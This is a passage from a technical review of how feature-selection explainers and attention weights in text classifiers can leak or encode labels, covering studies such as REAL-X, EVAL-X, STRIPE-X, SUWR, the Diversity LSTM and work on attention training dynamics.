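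*Hide&Seek* proves a similar result without requiring different features in each branch. If all that matters is whether a feature lies above or below some threshold, the selector can show the feature on one side and hide it on the other. A blank then means that the feature is on the hidden side. A switch that is equally likely to fall on either side can therefore be missing from half of all explanations without reducing accuracy.

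Both papers tested this on artificial data with 11 random numbers, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others determine the label, so a correct explanation always includes the eleventh. In Jethani and colleagues' tests, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, depending on the data set. In *Hide&Seek*, L2X selected it in about 58% of cases and INVASE in about 51%. Lemma 2 predicts a rate of zero, but Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rate to incomplete training. L2X must always select k features, so including the eleventh number may carry no penalty.

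### Scoring selections with a separate predictor

A code works only if the predictor has learned it, so Jethani and colleagues score selections with EVAL-X, a separate predictor that never trains on them. During its training, a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature of each example. Which features are hidden is then unrelated to the label, so the best EVAL-X can do is estimate the label's probability from the content of the visible features. Bai and colleagues' definition of an ideal explanation requires the same kind of unbiased estimate.

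REAL-X uses this idea in training. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, while its selector learns to pick a few features from which that predictor can find the label. To check whether any improvement came from separating the two, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which is trained the same way except that its predictor learns from the selector's choices. The four methods compared as follows on MNIST.

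| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

When EVAL-X predicts the digit from the single pixel L2X selects, it is about as accurate as random guessing among ten digits. BASE-X also loses far more accuracy than REAL-X under EVAL-X, which suggests that joint training causes the drop.

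The exact EVAL-X figures need some caution because coin flips hide about half of the features during training. EVAL-X was almost never trained on an image with only one visible pixel, so 11.4% may understate what that pixel reveals. The same problem would arise with 10 words from a 179-word review. For the data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X's scores were within 0.03 of those models' scores, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but that data has far fewer features than an image or a review.

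REAL-X also did well on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 images by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. On the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the switch, but it also selected more irrelevant features. These made up 10.7% of its selections in one data set, against 1.3% for INVASE.

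Training a new predictor on the selections, which is how Jethani and colleagues describe ROAR (remove and retrain), would be a poor substitute for EVAL-X. ROAR retrains a model on masked inputs so that it has seen blanks in training. But the new model is trained on the same pairing of masks and labels as the old one. In the headline example, it would also learn that a visible third word means sport, and the code would get a high score. *Don't be fooled* (2023) raises the same objection to retraining.

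### A formal definition and a stricter test

Puli and colleagues describe ROAR differently, as retraining on the features that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is good, those features should not predict the label. They show that this version can miss encoding too, using an example with three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is 1, and matches b 90% of the time when c is 0. An explanation method shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. The remaining flips don't help predict the label, so the method gets the best possible ROAR score, even though it never shows c.

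It does count as encoding under their definition, because learning which flip the method selected changes the label's probability. Given only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). Learning that the method chose to show a reveals that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions. First, the visible values do not determine whether the method would make this selection. That holds here because a can be 1 whatever c is. Second, for the same visible values, the label's probability depends on whether the method made this selection. Here, the probability is 0.9 if the method showed a and 0.5 if it did not.

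EVAL-X only partly detects encoding in this sense. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the label, so values closer to zero are better. We can work out the ideal scores for the coin flips:

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| c and the flip that matters | no | −0.33 |
| only the flip that matters | yes | −0.44 |
| always a | no | −0.61 |
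| always c | no | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if the explanation may show only one feature, the method that encodes gets the best score. This exception matters because people usually want short explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, the 10-token explanations that EVAL-X failed to flag reached 83.7% accuracy under it.

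Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a large constant, 20 in their experiments, times the mutual information between the label and the selection given the visible values. For the encoding method above, the mutual information is about 0.10, so the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. A predictor that ignored the input and gave each label a probability of one half would score −0.69, and they prove that explanations that don't encode cannot score worse than that. In practice, trained models estimate the penalty, and a bad estimate could also push an explanation that doesn't encode below −0.69.

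### What random masks leave possible

When Puli and colleagues allowed REAL-X to select only one feature, its selections matched the encoding pattern on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation like the coin flips, and on every input in a similar task with pictures of cats and dogs. *Hide&Seek* still lists REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, because its predictor trains separately from its selector. In that paper's tests, REAL-X always found the switch. The results probably differ because of how many features REAL-X could select. Showing the switch helps the predictor when REAL-X can select enough features, but a limit of one leaves no room to add it.

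REAL-X prevents arbitrary codes because its predictor is trained on random masks, so it doesn't learn to link a visible "again" in third place with a particular label. But its selector still reads the whole text. If a review contains both "superb" and "dull", the selector can work out the overall verdict and show whichever word agrees with it. The predictor then gets the right answer from a word that really does support the label, but a person can't see what decided between "superb" and "dull".

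Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive a condition that also rules this out. A selection leaks no information about the label or the hidden features if and only if its probability depends only on the values of the features it shows, so changing a hidden word must not change the chance of making the same selection.

SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion) meets the condition by starting with every feature hidden and revealing features in rounds. In each round, a network that receives only the features revealed so far either stops or chooses what to reveal next. It can never hide a revealed feature again. Once the network stops, the predictor classifies the input from the revealed features. A word that stays hidden cannot have influenced the selection, because the network never received it.

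In one test, Oosterhuis and colleagues used all 1,024 combinations of ten binary features and calculated the best accuracy that any method could reach without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data, all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it. On the data with 11 random numbers, SUWR predicted better on a separate test set than the other four methods whenever there was a switch. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage makes the other methods more prone to overfitting.

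The guarantee against leakage limits SUWR, which has to make its first choice before any of the text is visible. If a method may show only one feature, and every combination of feature values can occur, a choice free of leakage cannot adapt to the input. To highlight "dull" in "the film was dull", SUWR might have to reveal other words first, and those words would stay in the explanation. Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on artificial data and small images, where a few rounds are enough, but not on long texts.

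*Hide&Seek* keeps joint training but, instead of blanking features out, blends each one with a random value drawn from the data. The less important a feature seems, the more of the random value goes into the blend. This leaves the predictor no obvious sign of what is missing, and *Hide&Seek* found the switch in a median of 100% of cases. The paper also argues that leakage is impossible with yes-or-no masks and ideal replacement values, but it treats the set of selected features as fixed.

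A selector that reads the whole text can get around this. Suppose reviews open with "I" or "The" equally often, whatever else they contain. The selector could keep the opening word if it is "I" in a positive review or "The" in a negative one, and otherwise replace it with a random draw from the two. The predictor would then receive "I" in 75% of positive reviews and 25% of negative ones. This violates Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition, because the decision to keep the opening word depends on words that stay hidden.

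### What carries over to soft attention

An attention layer also trains together with the network that uses its output, and the experiment with default tokens showed that the layer can encode the label too. But neither lemma applies to soft attention.

Both lemmas depend on a penalty for each selected feature, or on a tight limit like L2X's k. Ordinary attention has neither. Its weights must add up to 1, but they can be uniform or concentrated in a single sharp peak. In the headline example, the code scores better than the real evidence because its penalty is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Without a penalty, the objective would score the two equally.

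Soft weights also don't hide any word completely, since even a word with a very small weight can affect the result if its value vector is large enough. An attention layer can pass on "City", "win" and "again" together, whereas a selector that may show only one word has to encode the label in its choice of word when no single word determines the label.

Attention weights are also harder for the downstream part of the model to recover than a hard mask. A predictor can recover a hard mask exactly by seeing which tokens are blanked out. With attention, the downstream part receives a context vector, which is a weighted average of the token vectors, so it is hard to tell how the weight was divided among tokens with similar vectors.

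Puli and colleagues' definition does not transfer directly either. If every word has some weight, the method selects every word in every text, and a selection that never varies cannot encode anything. Applying the definition would require choosing a cutoff, such as the ten words with the largest weights. The test would then assess a list that someone might read off a heat map, but the rest of the classifier receives a mixture of all the words.

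Chen and colleagues' *Learning to Explain* describes soft attention as computing each feature's weight from that feature alone, which would make it hard to encode the answer in the weights. In a recurrent text classifier, however, each feature is a hidden state that can include information from other words. A large weight on "again" could therefore pass on information from "City win", even if the weights themselves don't encode the answer.

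## What attention adds after the text has already been encoded

A recurrent classifier computes its attention weights after the encoder has already mixed the words of the text together. Bibal and colleagues call the weight on a word such as "film" imprecise because it also falls indirectly on the word's context. How much this matters depends on how thoroughly the encoder mixes the words and how far it has already determined the label.

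### How much of the text each hidden state contains

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how much each hidden state mixes information from different words in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. For each state, they calculated how strongly a small change in each word's vector would change the state's length. They scaled these influences to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. On their scale, 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means every word has the same influence.

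They tested networks with a two-way LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent encoder. With ordinary attention, the average entropy was 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on newsgroup messages and 0.93 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews. Attention spread evenly over about 40 words of a 179-word review would have an entropy of 0.71, and attention spread evenly over about 14 words of a 17-word sentence would have an entropy of 0.93.

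This measure would miss a word that turned a hidden state in a new direction without changing its length, and the entropy does not show whether "film" has the most influence on its own state. But in every model, the attention weights correlated more strongly with the gradient importance of the hidden states than with that of the words, as one would expect if the states were mixed. Meister and colleagues also tried sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. The mixing hardly changed (0.72 on IMDB), so even a heat map that highlights only a few words can be based on vectors that each combine many words.

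Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that training for classification does not reward the encoder for keeping a word's information in that word's hidden state, and that LSTMs have a built-in tendency to forget.

The effect on the prediction follows from the formula for the context vector. Let h̄ be the plain average of the hidden states and d_i the difference between h_i and that average. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the total that decides the label splits into two parts:

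θ · h_α = θ · h̄ + Σ_i α_i (θ · d_i)

The first part is the total under uniform attention, and it stays the same whatever the weights are. Attention contributes only the second part.

Suppose the encoder has already encoded "the film was dull" as negative, and the values θ · h_i for its four words are −1.8, −2.1, −1.8 and −2.3. Their average is −2, which gives a probability of 0.12 that the review is positive. The earlier weights of 0.08, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.61 give a total of −2.17 and a probability of 0.10. Even if all the weight went to one word, the probability would stay between 0.09 and 0.14. The weights have almost no effect on the prediction, so attention does little selecting or encoding in such a network, even though the heat map would still show "dull" as by far the darkest word.

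### Hidden states that point in similar directions

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that similar hidden states explain why shuffling the attention weights often changes so little. They measure the similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

conicity = (1/T) Σ_i cos(h_i, h̄)

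The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Random vectors have a cosine slightly above 0, about 1/√T, because each one is part of the mean. Across 14 classification, inference and question-answering tasks, the hidden states of an ordinary LSTM had an average conicity between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors.

Mohankumar and colleagues propose two remedies. Their Orthogonal LSTM takes the state ĥ_t that an ordinary LSTM would produce and removes the part that points along m, the sum of the earlier states:

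h_t = ĥ_t − ((ĥ_t · m) / (m · m)) m

Their Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary encoder but adds λ times the conicity to the training loss, with λ set to 0.5 for most data sets. The added term encourages hidden states to point in different directions. The table shows the results for sentiment classification. The last column is for a network with attention but no recurrent encoder, so each attention weight belongs to a single word.

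| Data set | Conicity, ordinary LSTM | Conicity, Diversity LSTM | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, Diversity LSTM | Accuracy without a recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.79% | 79.95% | 80.05% |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.49% | 88.54% | 88.29% |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.60% | 95.40% | 92.85% |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.73% | 92.90% | 87.88% |

The Diversity LSTM lost little accuracy, but on SST and IMDB it did only about as well as the network without a recurrent encoder, so someone who wanted readable weights could have used the simpler network for those data sets. On Yelp and Amazon reviews, the Diversity LSTM kept most of the benefit of reading words in context.

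Its attention weights were also more closely related to its predictions. In several data sets, Mohankumar and colleagues had to erase a large fraction of the ordinary LSTM's hidden states, starting with the most heavily weighted, before its prediction changed. The Diversity and Orthogonal LSTMs' predictions changed much sooner, and shuffling the attention weights altered their outputs far more. The correlation between attention and gradient importance rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp and from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on one task with two input texts.

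They also trained a separate selector to find a small set of words from which each classifier could still predict accurately. On IMDB, the ordinary LSTM gave 47% of its attention to these words and the Diversity LSTM gave 76%, even though the words selected for the Diversity LSTM made up a smaller part of the review (17% against 22%).

Attention to punctuation fell too. On Yelp, where 11.0% of tokens were punctuation marks, the ordinary LSTM gave them 28.6% of its attention and the Diversity LSTM gave them 3.1%. On Amazon, the share fell from 34.0% to 13.8%, still above the 10.5% that uniform attention would give. The more ordinary explanation for a heavy weight on a full stop is that the LSTM has read the sentence by then, so the hidden state there may be a good summary of it, but the weight could also be a code for the label.

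Fifteen computer science graduates compared heat maps from the two networks, with three judging each text. By majority vote, they preferred the Diversity LSTM's map for 72.3% of Yelp reviews, so its maps were also more plausible.

Conicity has limits as an explanation. A value of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46° from the mean, so the hidden states are similar but far from identical. Two states at that angle can still have opposite values of θ · h_i, which determine how much the weights matter. Low conicity also doesn't guarantee that the state for "film" mainly represents "film", because the penalty only requires the states to differ from one another.

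### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder address that last point directly. They add a penalty to the training loss for the distance between each hidden state h_t and the embedding e_t of its own word:

(δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

They call this method tying, and they tried values from 1 to 30 for the constant δ, which sets its strength. A second method hides 15% of the words at random and trains the encoder to predict them from the hidden states at their positions, alongside the classification task. For comparison, they tried two simple changes to the network, appending each word's embedding to its hidden state or adding the two together.

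To measure how much information about a word is kept in its hidden state, they estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states. They grouped up to a million vectors of each kind, all for the same 1,000 words, into 1,000 clusters, then calculated how well one set of clusters predicts the other. They also passed each hidden state through the output layer by itself, as if it had received all the attention. If most words are neutral, the average probability this gives the predicted label in correctly classified texts should be near 0.5. The results for IMDB, with the form of attention described earlier, were as follows.

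| Network | F1 score | Loss when the weights are shuffled | Mutual information | Average probability from one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3 | 13.4 | 2.46 | 0.625 |
| Embedding appended | 88.3 | 14.0 | – | – |
| Embedding added | – | – | 5.00 | 0.609 |
| Tying | 87.1 | 43.3 | 5.19 | 0.533 |
| Predicting hidden words | 87.5 | 26.5 | 3.73 | 0.562 |

The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive texts it finds. Tying lowered F1 by about one point and made the prediction depend far more on the weights. Adding the embedding to the hidden state raised the mutual information almost as much as tying did, but the average probability from one state hardly changed. Tutek and Šnajder report that this network and the one with appended embeddings scored similarly when the weights were changed. Keeping the word in the hidden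 state is therefore not enough, because the output layer can still rely on the context also in that state.

The last column helps explain why shuffling affects some data sets more than others. On AG News, where the task was to tell world news from business news, a single hidden state from the ordinary network gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.887. Nearly any word's state was therefore enough to predict the label, and shuffling the weights lowered the score by only 3.9 points. The average probability was 0.712 on SST, 0.625 on IMDB and 0.568 on a set of hospital discharge summaries, and the losses from shuffling rose in that order, to 5.0, 13.4 and 22.4 points. A task with newsgroup messages about baseball and hockey didn't fit the pattern, with a probability of 0.811 and a loss of 14.1 points.

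Losses in F1 can look more dramatic than losses in accuracy. On the discharge summaries, uniform weights reduced one tied network's F1 from 91.0 to 0, so it no longer identified any positive cases, though it may still have classified all the negative cases correctly.

Attention contributed even less when the encoder was deeper. In preliminary tests on IMDB, shuffling lowered the ordinary network's score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With tying, the drops were 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points. Tutek and Šnajder also found that the weights in one version of attention always ended up uniform after training unless they changed the default starting values.

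They conclude that tying makes attention more faithful, though "by no means foolproof". But they define faithful weights as those that fall on words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. Shuffling would also disrupt a code for the label, so the larger losses alone don't show that the tied networks select important words. Tying does make such a code harder to learn, because the hidden states used to compute the attention scores contain less information about the surrounding text.

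### Attention as a gate

Vashishth and colleagues argue that when a classifier has only one input text, its attention layer is equivalent to a gating unit, so the weights "cannot be interpreted as attention" or as the reasons for a prediction.

They take their definition of a gate from Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*. A gate multiplies each entry of a vector by a number between 0 and 1:

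output = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here X is the input, f and g are learned functions, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. To get attention, Vashishth and colleagues let f return its input unchanged, set g(X) = c · tanh(WX + b), and replace σ with softmax. Summing the results over all tokens gives the context vector.

The last replacement changes more than the argument allows for, because a sigmoid gate depends only on its own word's score, while a softmax weight depends on the scores of all the words. With the earlier scores of 0, 1, 0 and 2 for "the film was dull", sigmoid gates would be 0.50, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.88. If the score for "dull" rose to 4, its gate would rise to 0.98 and the gate for "film" would stay at 0.73. Under softmax, the weight on "dull" would rise from 0.61 to 0.92, and the weight on "film" would fall from 0.22 to 0.05. Sigmoid gates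 can also all be nearly open or nearly closed, whereas attention weights always add up to 1. Dauphin and colleagues' gate also has a separate value for every entry of a vector, while attention has one weight for the whole vector.

Attention could still select words even if it were a gate. Dauphin and colleagues write that their gates let a model "select which words or features are relevant" for predicting the next word. Calling the attention layer a gate describes how it computes its output, but leaves open whether high weights mark important words.

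Vashishth and colleagues expect attention weights to be interpretable when the layer computes them from two vectors that both depend on the input. In the ordinary classifier, only the word's encoding, h_i, depends on the input. But h_i already includes context, so the word's score can reflect how it relates to the rest of the text. In Bai and colleagues' default-token experiment, both vectors depended on the input, yet much of the weight went to meaningless tokens.

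### Replacing the learned weights

The experiments in the same paper are more informative than the proposition. Vashishth and colleagues first used uniform weights instead of learned ones during both training and testing, similar to a baseline that Wiegreffe and Pinter used. They also trained the network with ordinary attention and made the weights uniform only at inference, when it classified new texts. In a third test, they shuffled the learned weights at inference. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, except in the last row, which gives the change in BLEU, a translation score.

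| Task | Score with learned weights | Uniform throughout | Uniform at inference | Shuffled at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (two texts) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| English–German translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

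On the four data sets with one input text, they also tested the two-level attention network of Yang and colleagues. Averaged over both designs, training with uniform weights lowered scores by about 0.5 points, and imposing uniform weights only at inference lowered them by 3.9. The small loss from training with uniform weights shows that these tasks barely require learned weights, since the encoder can learn to put what the classifier needs into a plain average. The larger loss from imposing them at inference shows that a network trained with attention learns to use its weights, as both the selection reading and the encoding reading predict. This larger loss varied by data set, from about one point on SST and AG News to more than six on IMDB and Yelp.

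### A second text that arrives only through the weights

The losses are much larger on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Given a first sentence, the premise, a classifier must decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Vashishth and colleagues take the larger losses on such tasks as support for their proposition and conclude that attention weights are interpretable there, but their equations suggest another explanation.

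For two texts, they encode the premise x and the hypothesis y separately, and compute the attention weights over the premise from

u_i = tanh(W₁ h_i^x + W₂ h_last^y)

where h_last^y is the final hidden state of the hypothesis. A softmax over the scores u_i · c gives the weights α_i, as before, and the classifier receives only

h_α = Σ_i α_i h_i^x

The hypothesis appears directly in the first formula and enters the second only through α_i. If the weights are uniform, h_α is the average of the premise's hidden states, and the classifier has no information about the hypothesis.

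We can check this inference against the scores. Subtracting 41.8 from 75.7 leaves 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, report that always choosing the most common label in SNLI gives 34.3%. The premise alone is almost useless because crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. The hypothesis alone is much more informative. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone and reached 67.0%, helped by the crowd workers' habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" in contradictions. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 64% and 72% for two other hypothesis-only classifiers. If the hypothesis had reached Vashishth and colleagues' classifier by any other route,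 accuracy should have stayed well above 34%.

In this design, then, the weights have to work as an encoding. The instructions for SNLI's crowd workers gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. The network encodes the two texts separately, so the premise's hidden states are the same in both cases, and only the weights can make h_α differ. If each premise word got the same weight with both hypotheses, the classifier would have to return the same label twice. The pattern of weights must therefore encode whether the hypothesis agrees with the premise or conflicts with it. Both hypotheses bear on the word "field", so a person who sees it darkened on a heat map can't tell from that word whether the hypothesis agrees or conflicts.

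An earlier network with a second route behaved quite differently. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, combined the weighted average r of the premise with h_N, the last state after reading both texts:

h* = tanh(W_p r + W_x h_N)

Their network reached 82.3% accuracy on SNLI with attention, compared with 80.9% for a comparable network without it. They warned readers to interpret the attention weights with care, because the network could also use information that did not pass through attention. When Vashishth and colleagues trained a variant of this design with uniform weights, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 33.9%. This drop to chance suggests that their version left out the direct route through h_N.

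Translation falls between these cases. When the attention weights are kept uniform throughout training, the decoder receives an average of the source sentence at every step, along with the words it has already produced. The score fell by a third, from 31.3 to 20.9, so the decoder could still use much of the source.

### What people made of the shuffled weights

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction. For each of two tasks, the annotators judged 200 samples, half with the original weights and half with shuffled ones. One task was sentiment classification on IMDB, and the other came from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?" The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

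| Task and weights | Top words judged relevant | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 22% | 24% |

On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights made most heat maps look meaningless, but 84% of the predictions were still correct, far more than someone judging by the heat maps would have expected. On bAbI, only 24% were still correct. The answer to a bAbI question is usually a word in the story, so a weight on "garden" can pass on the answer itself. The weights depend on the question, so the layer encodes the question by selecting the answer. On SNLI, by contrast, the label is never a word in the premise.

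In one example from Vashishth and colleagues, a review calls a film "great" and then says "Too bad" that it is not available on home video. The words "great", "too" and "bad" received the most weight. The researchers treat this as a sign of gating, since both positive and negative words got high weights. But a layer that selected important evidence would also give both high weights, leaving the later part of the model to weigh the praise against the complaint.

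They also shuffled the attention weights of BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text before they trained it on each task. As they shuffled more layers together, performance dropped substantially, even on tasks with a single input text. They attribute the drop to self-attention, which scores tokens relative to another token of the text and so falls outside the proposition. But BERT has no recurrent encoder beneath its attention layers. Those layers mix information between tokens themselves, so shuffling their weights scrambles the encoding of the text. It would be fairer to compare this with scrambling the LSTM than with shuffling the weights of the one attention layer on top of it.

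### How attention changes the encoder

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *How does Attention Affect the Model?* that adding an attention layer changes the gradients during training, so the encoder learns different hidden states. Comparing networks with and without attention therefore also means comparing two different encoders.

Zhang and colleagues study the change through the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For three points that don't lie on a line, it is a triangle. The context vector is a weighted average of the hidden states, so it always lies inside this region. They treat the region as the meaning of the text and its centre as the main idea. They trained several types of recurrent network on SST and AG News, with and without attention, and compared the regions for the embeddings and the hidden states.

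With attention, the regions for the embeddings stayed much the same, but those for the hidden states became smaller. The two sets of regions also overlapped more, and their centres moved closer together. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention makes the hidden states more precise and keeps them closer to the words. If so, attention would partly counteract the mixing that makes its weights hard to interpret.

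This conclusion is doubtful because of how Zhang and colleagues measured the regions. Hidden states usually have a hundred or more entries, and the convex hull of a 17-word sentence has no volume in so many dimensions, just as a triangle has no volume in three. They therefore used t-SNE to reduce the vectors to two dimensions and measured areas there. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve areas or long distances, and regions that are separate in the full space can overlap in two dimensions. A smaller area could come from the reduction rather than from the encoder. Measuring distances between the original vectors, or the spread of their values θ · h_i, would avoid the problem.

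Their accuracy figures don't depend on t-SNE. On SST, attention raised a simple one-way recurrent network from 84.8% to 94.8%, a one-way LSTM from 91.8% to 94.6%, and a two-way LSTM from 94.1% to 95.1%. Attention added less to encoders that were already more accurate without it. These scores are for validation data, though, and are about ten points higher than those the other studies report for SST, so the set-ups may not be comparable.

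Spliethöver, Klaff and Heuer (2019), in *Is It Worth the Attention?*, found no gain from adding attention as an extra encoding layer before a bidirectional LSTM. When the network marked which words of a student essay belong to an argument, its F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.84 with attention. In a larger network with two LSTMs in a row, an attention layer between them lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.67, perhaps because the vectors at that point had only four entries. They trained each network only once, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

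## Which words training pushes attention towards

Gradient descent often moves attention weight towards important words, even though the training objective doesn't reward the attention layer for marking them. This is the best theoretical argument for the view that attention picks out important words. The argument is easiest to follow in a network with no encoder, where the attention layer averages word embeddings and each vector represents a single word.

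### How one gradient step moves the weights

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, track two scores for each word during training. The attention score, a_i = (h_i · c) / λ, is the input to the softmax, where λ is a scaling factor chosen in advance. The polarity score, s_i = θ · h_i, measures how far the word pushes the output towards one label. Without an encoder, a word has the same two scores in every text, but its attention weight also depends on the other words present.

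The total s = Σ_i α_i s_i decides the label. Let y be +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and let P be the probability the network gives to the correct label. If training could adjust the scores directly, one gradient step would change them in proportion to:

change in a_i: y (1 − P) α_i (s_i − s)

change in s_i: y (1 − P) α_i

The first formula shows that a word gains attention if it favours the correct label more strongly than the text's weighted average does. The second shows that every word's polarity moves towards the label of the text it appears in. Both changes are larger for words that already have more attention, and shrink as the network assigns the correct label a higher probability. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) derives a similar rule for the output layer, whose update includes each token's vector multiplied by its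 attention weight.

Suppose there are two training texts, the positive "superb film" and the negative "dull film". All attention scores start at 0, so every weight is 0.5. The polarity scores start at 1 for "superb", −1 for "dull" and 0 for "film". The total for "superb film" is 0.5, which gives P = 0.62. With a step size of 1, the attention score of "superb" rises by 0.38 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.09, and that of "film" falls by the same amount. The second text raises the attention score of "dull" in the same way and lowers that of "film" again.

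| Word | Attention score after one step | Polarity score after one step |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.09 | 1.19 |
| dull | 0.09 | −1.19 |
| film | −0.19 | 0 |

The polarity of "film" stays at 0 because the two texts push it in opposite directions. The weight on "superb" in its text has risen from 0.50 to 0.57, and P has risen from 0.62 to 0.66. Sun and Lu treat the change in a neutral word's attention score as close to zero. Here it is negative, but in both cases the gap between neutral words and the others widens.

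### How scaling weakens the link

In a real network, a word's polarity score and attention score both come from the same embedding, so they cannot change independently. When training raises a word's polarity, it moves the embedding along θ. If θ and c point partly in the same direction, this also raises the word's attention score.

Sun and Lu's full formula for the attention score therefore has an additional term proportional to (c · θ)/λ, which pushes the scores of positive and negative words in opposite directions. The term that favours both kinds of word over neutral ones is proportional to 1/λ², so it shrinks faster as λ grows. With a large λ, the attention score can become a second polarity score. With a small λ, the overlap between c and θ distorts how the network learns polarity.

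Sun and Lu tested a range of values with 100-dimensional embeddings. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| λ | SST, no encoder | SST, LSTM | IMDB, no encoder | IMDB, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 88.2 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 89.3 | 88.4 |

Dividing the attention scores by 0.001 multiplies every difference between them by a thousand, so one token can receive nearly all the weight. Accuracy then falls close to chance in the network without an encoder, but the LSTM loses little accuracy, probably because one of its hidden states can summarise much of the review.

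At λ = 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones on SST, IMDB and a set of newsgroup messages, as the theory predicts. At λ = 100 on SST, positive words had lower scores than neutral words. Accuracy barely fell, because all the attention scores were so small that the weights were nearly uniform and the polarity scores largely determined the classification. Adding a penalty on c · θ restored the expected pattern even for large λ, but didn't noticeably improve accuracy. So a classifier can be accurate whether or not its attention scores pick out the informative words.

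Sun and Lu counted a word as positive only if it occurred more than five times in positive texts and more than three quarters of its occurrences were in those texts. They counted a word as neutral only if its occurrences were split almost evenly between positive and negative texts. Their comparisons leave out the words in between.

A word can also get a high weight because the other words in the text have even lower scores. In the short text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the highest.

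### Learning what words mean before attending to them

If all words had the same polarity, s_i − s would be zero and the attention scores would not change, so the network has to learn something about the words first. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes training as two stages. While the attention weights are still nearly uniform, the network learns which words go with which labels. Attention then shifts to the words associated with the correct label.

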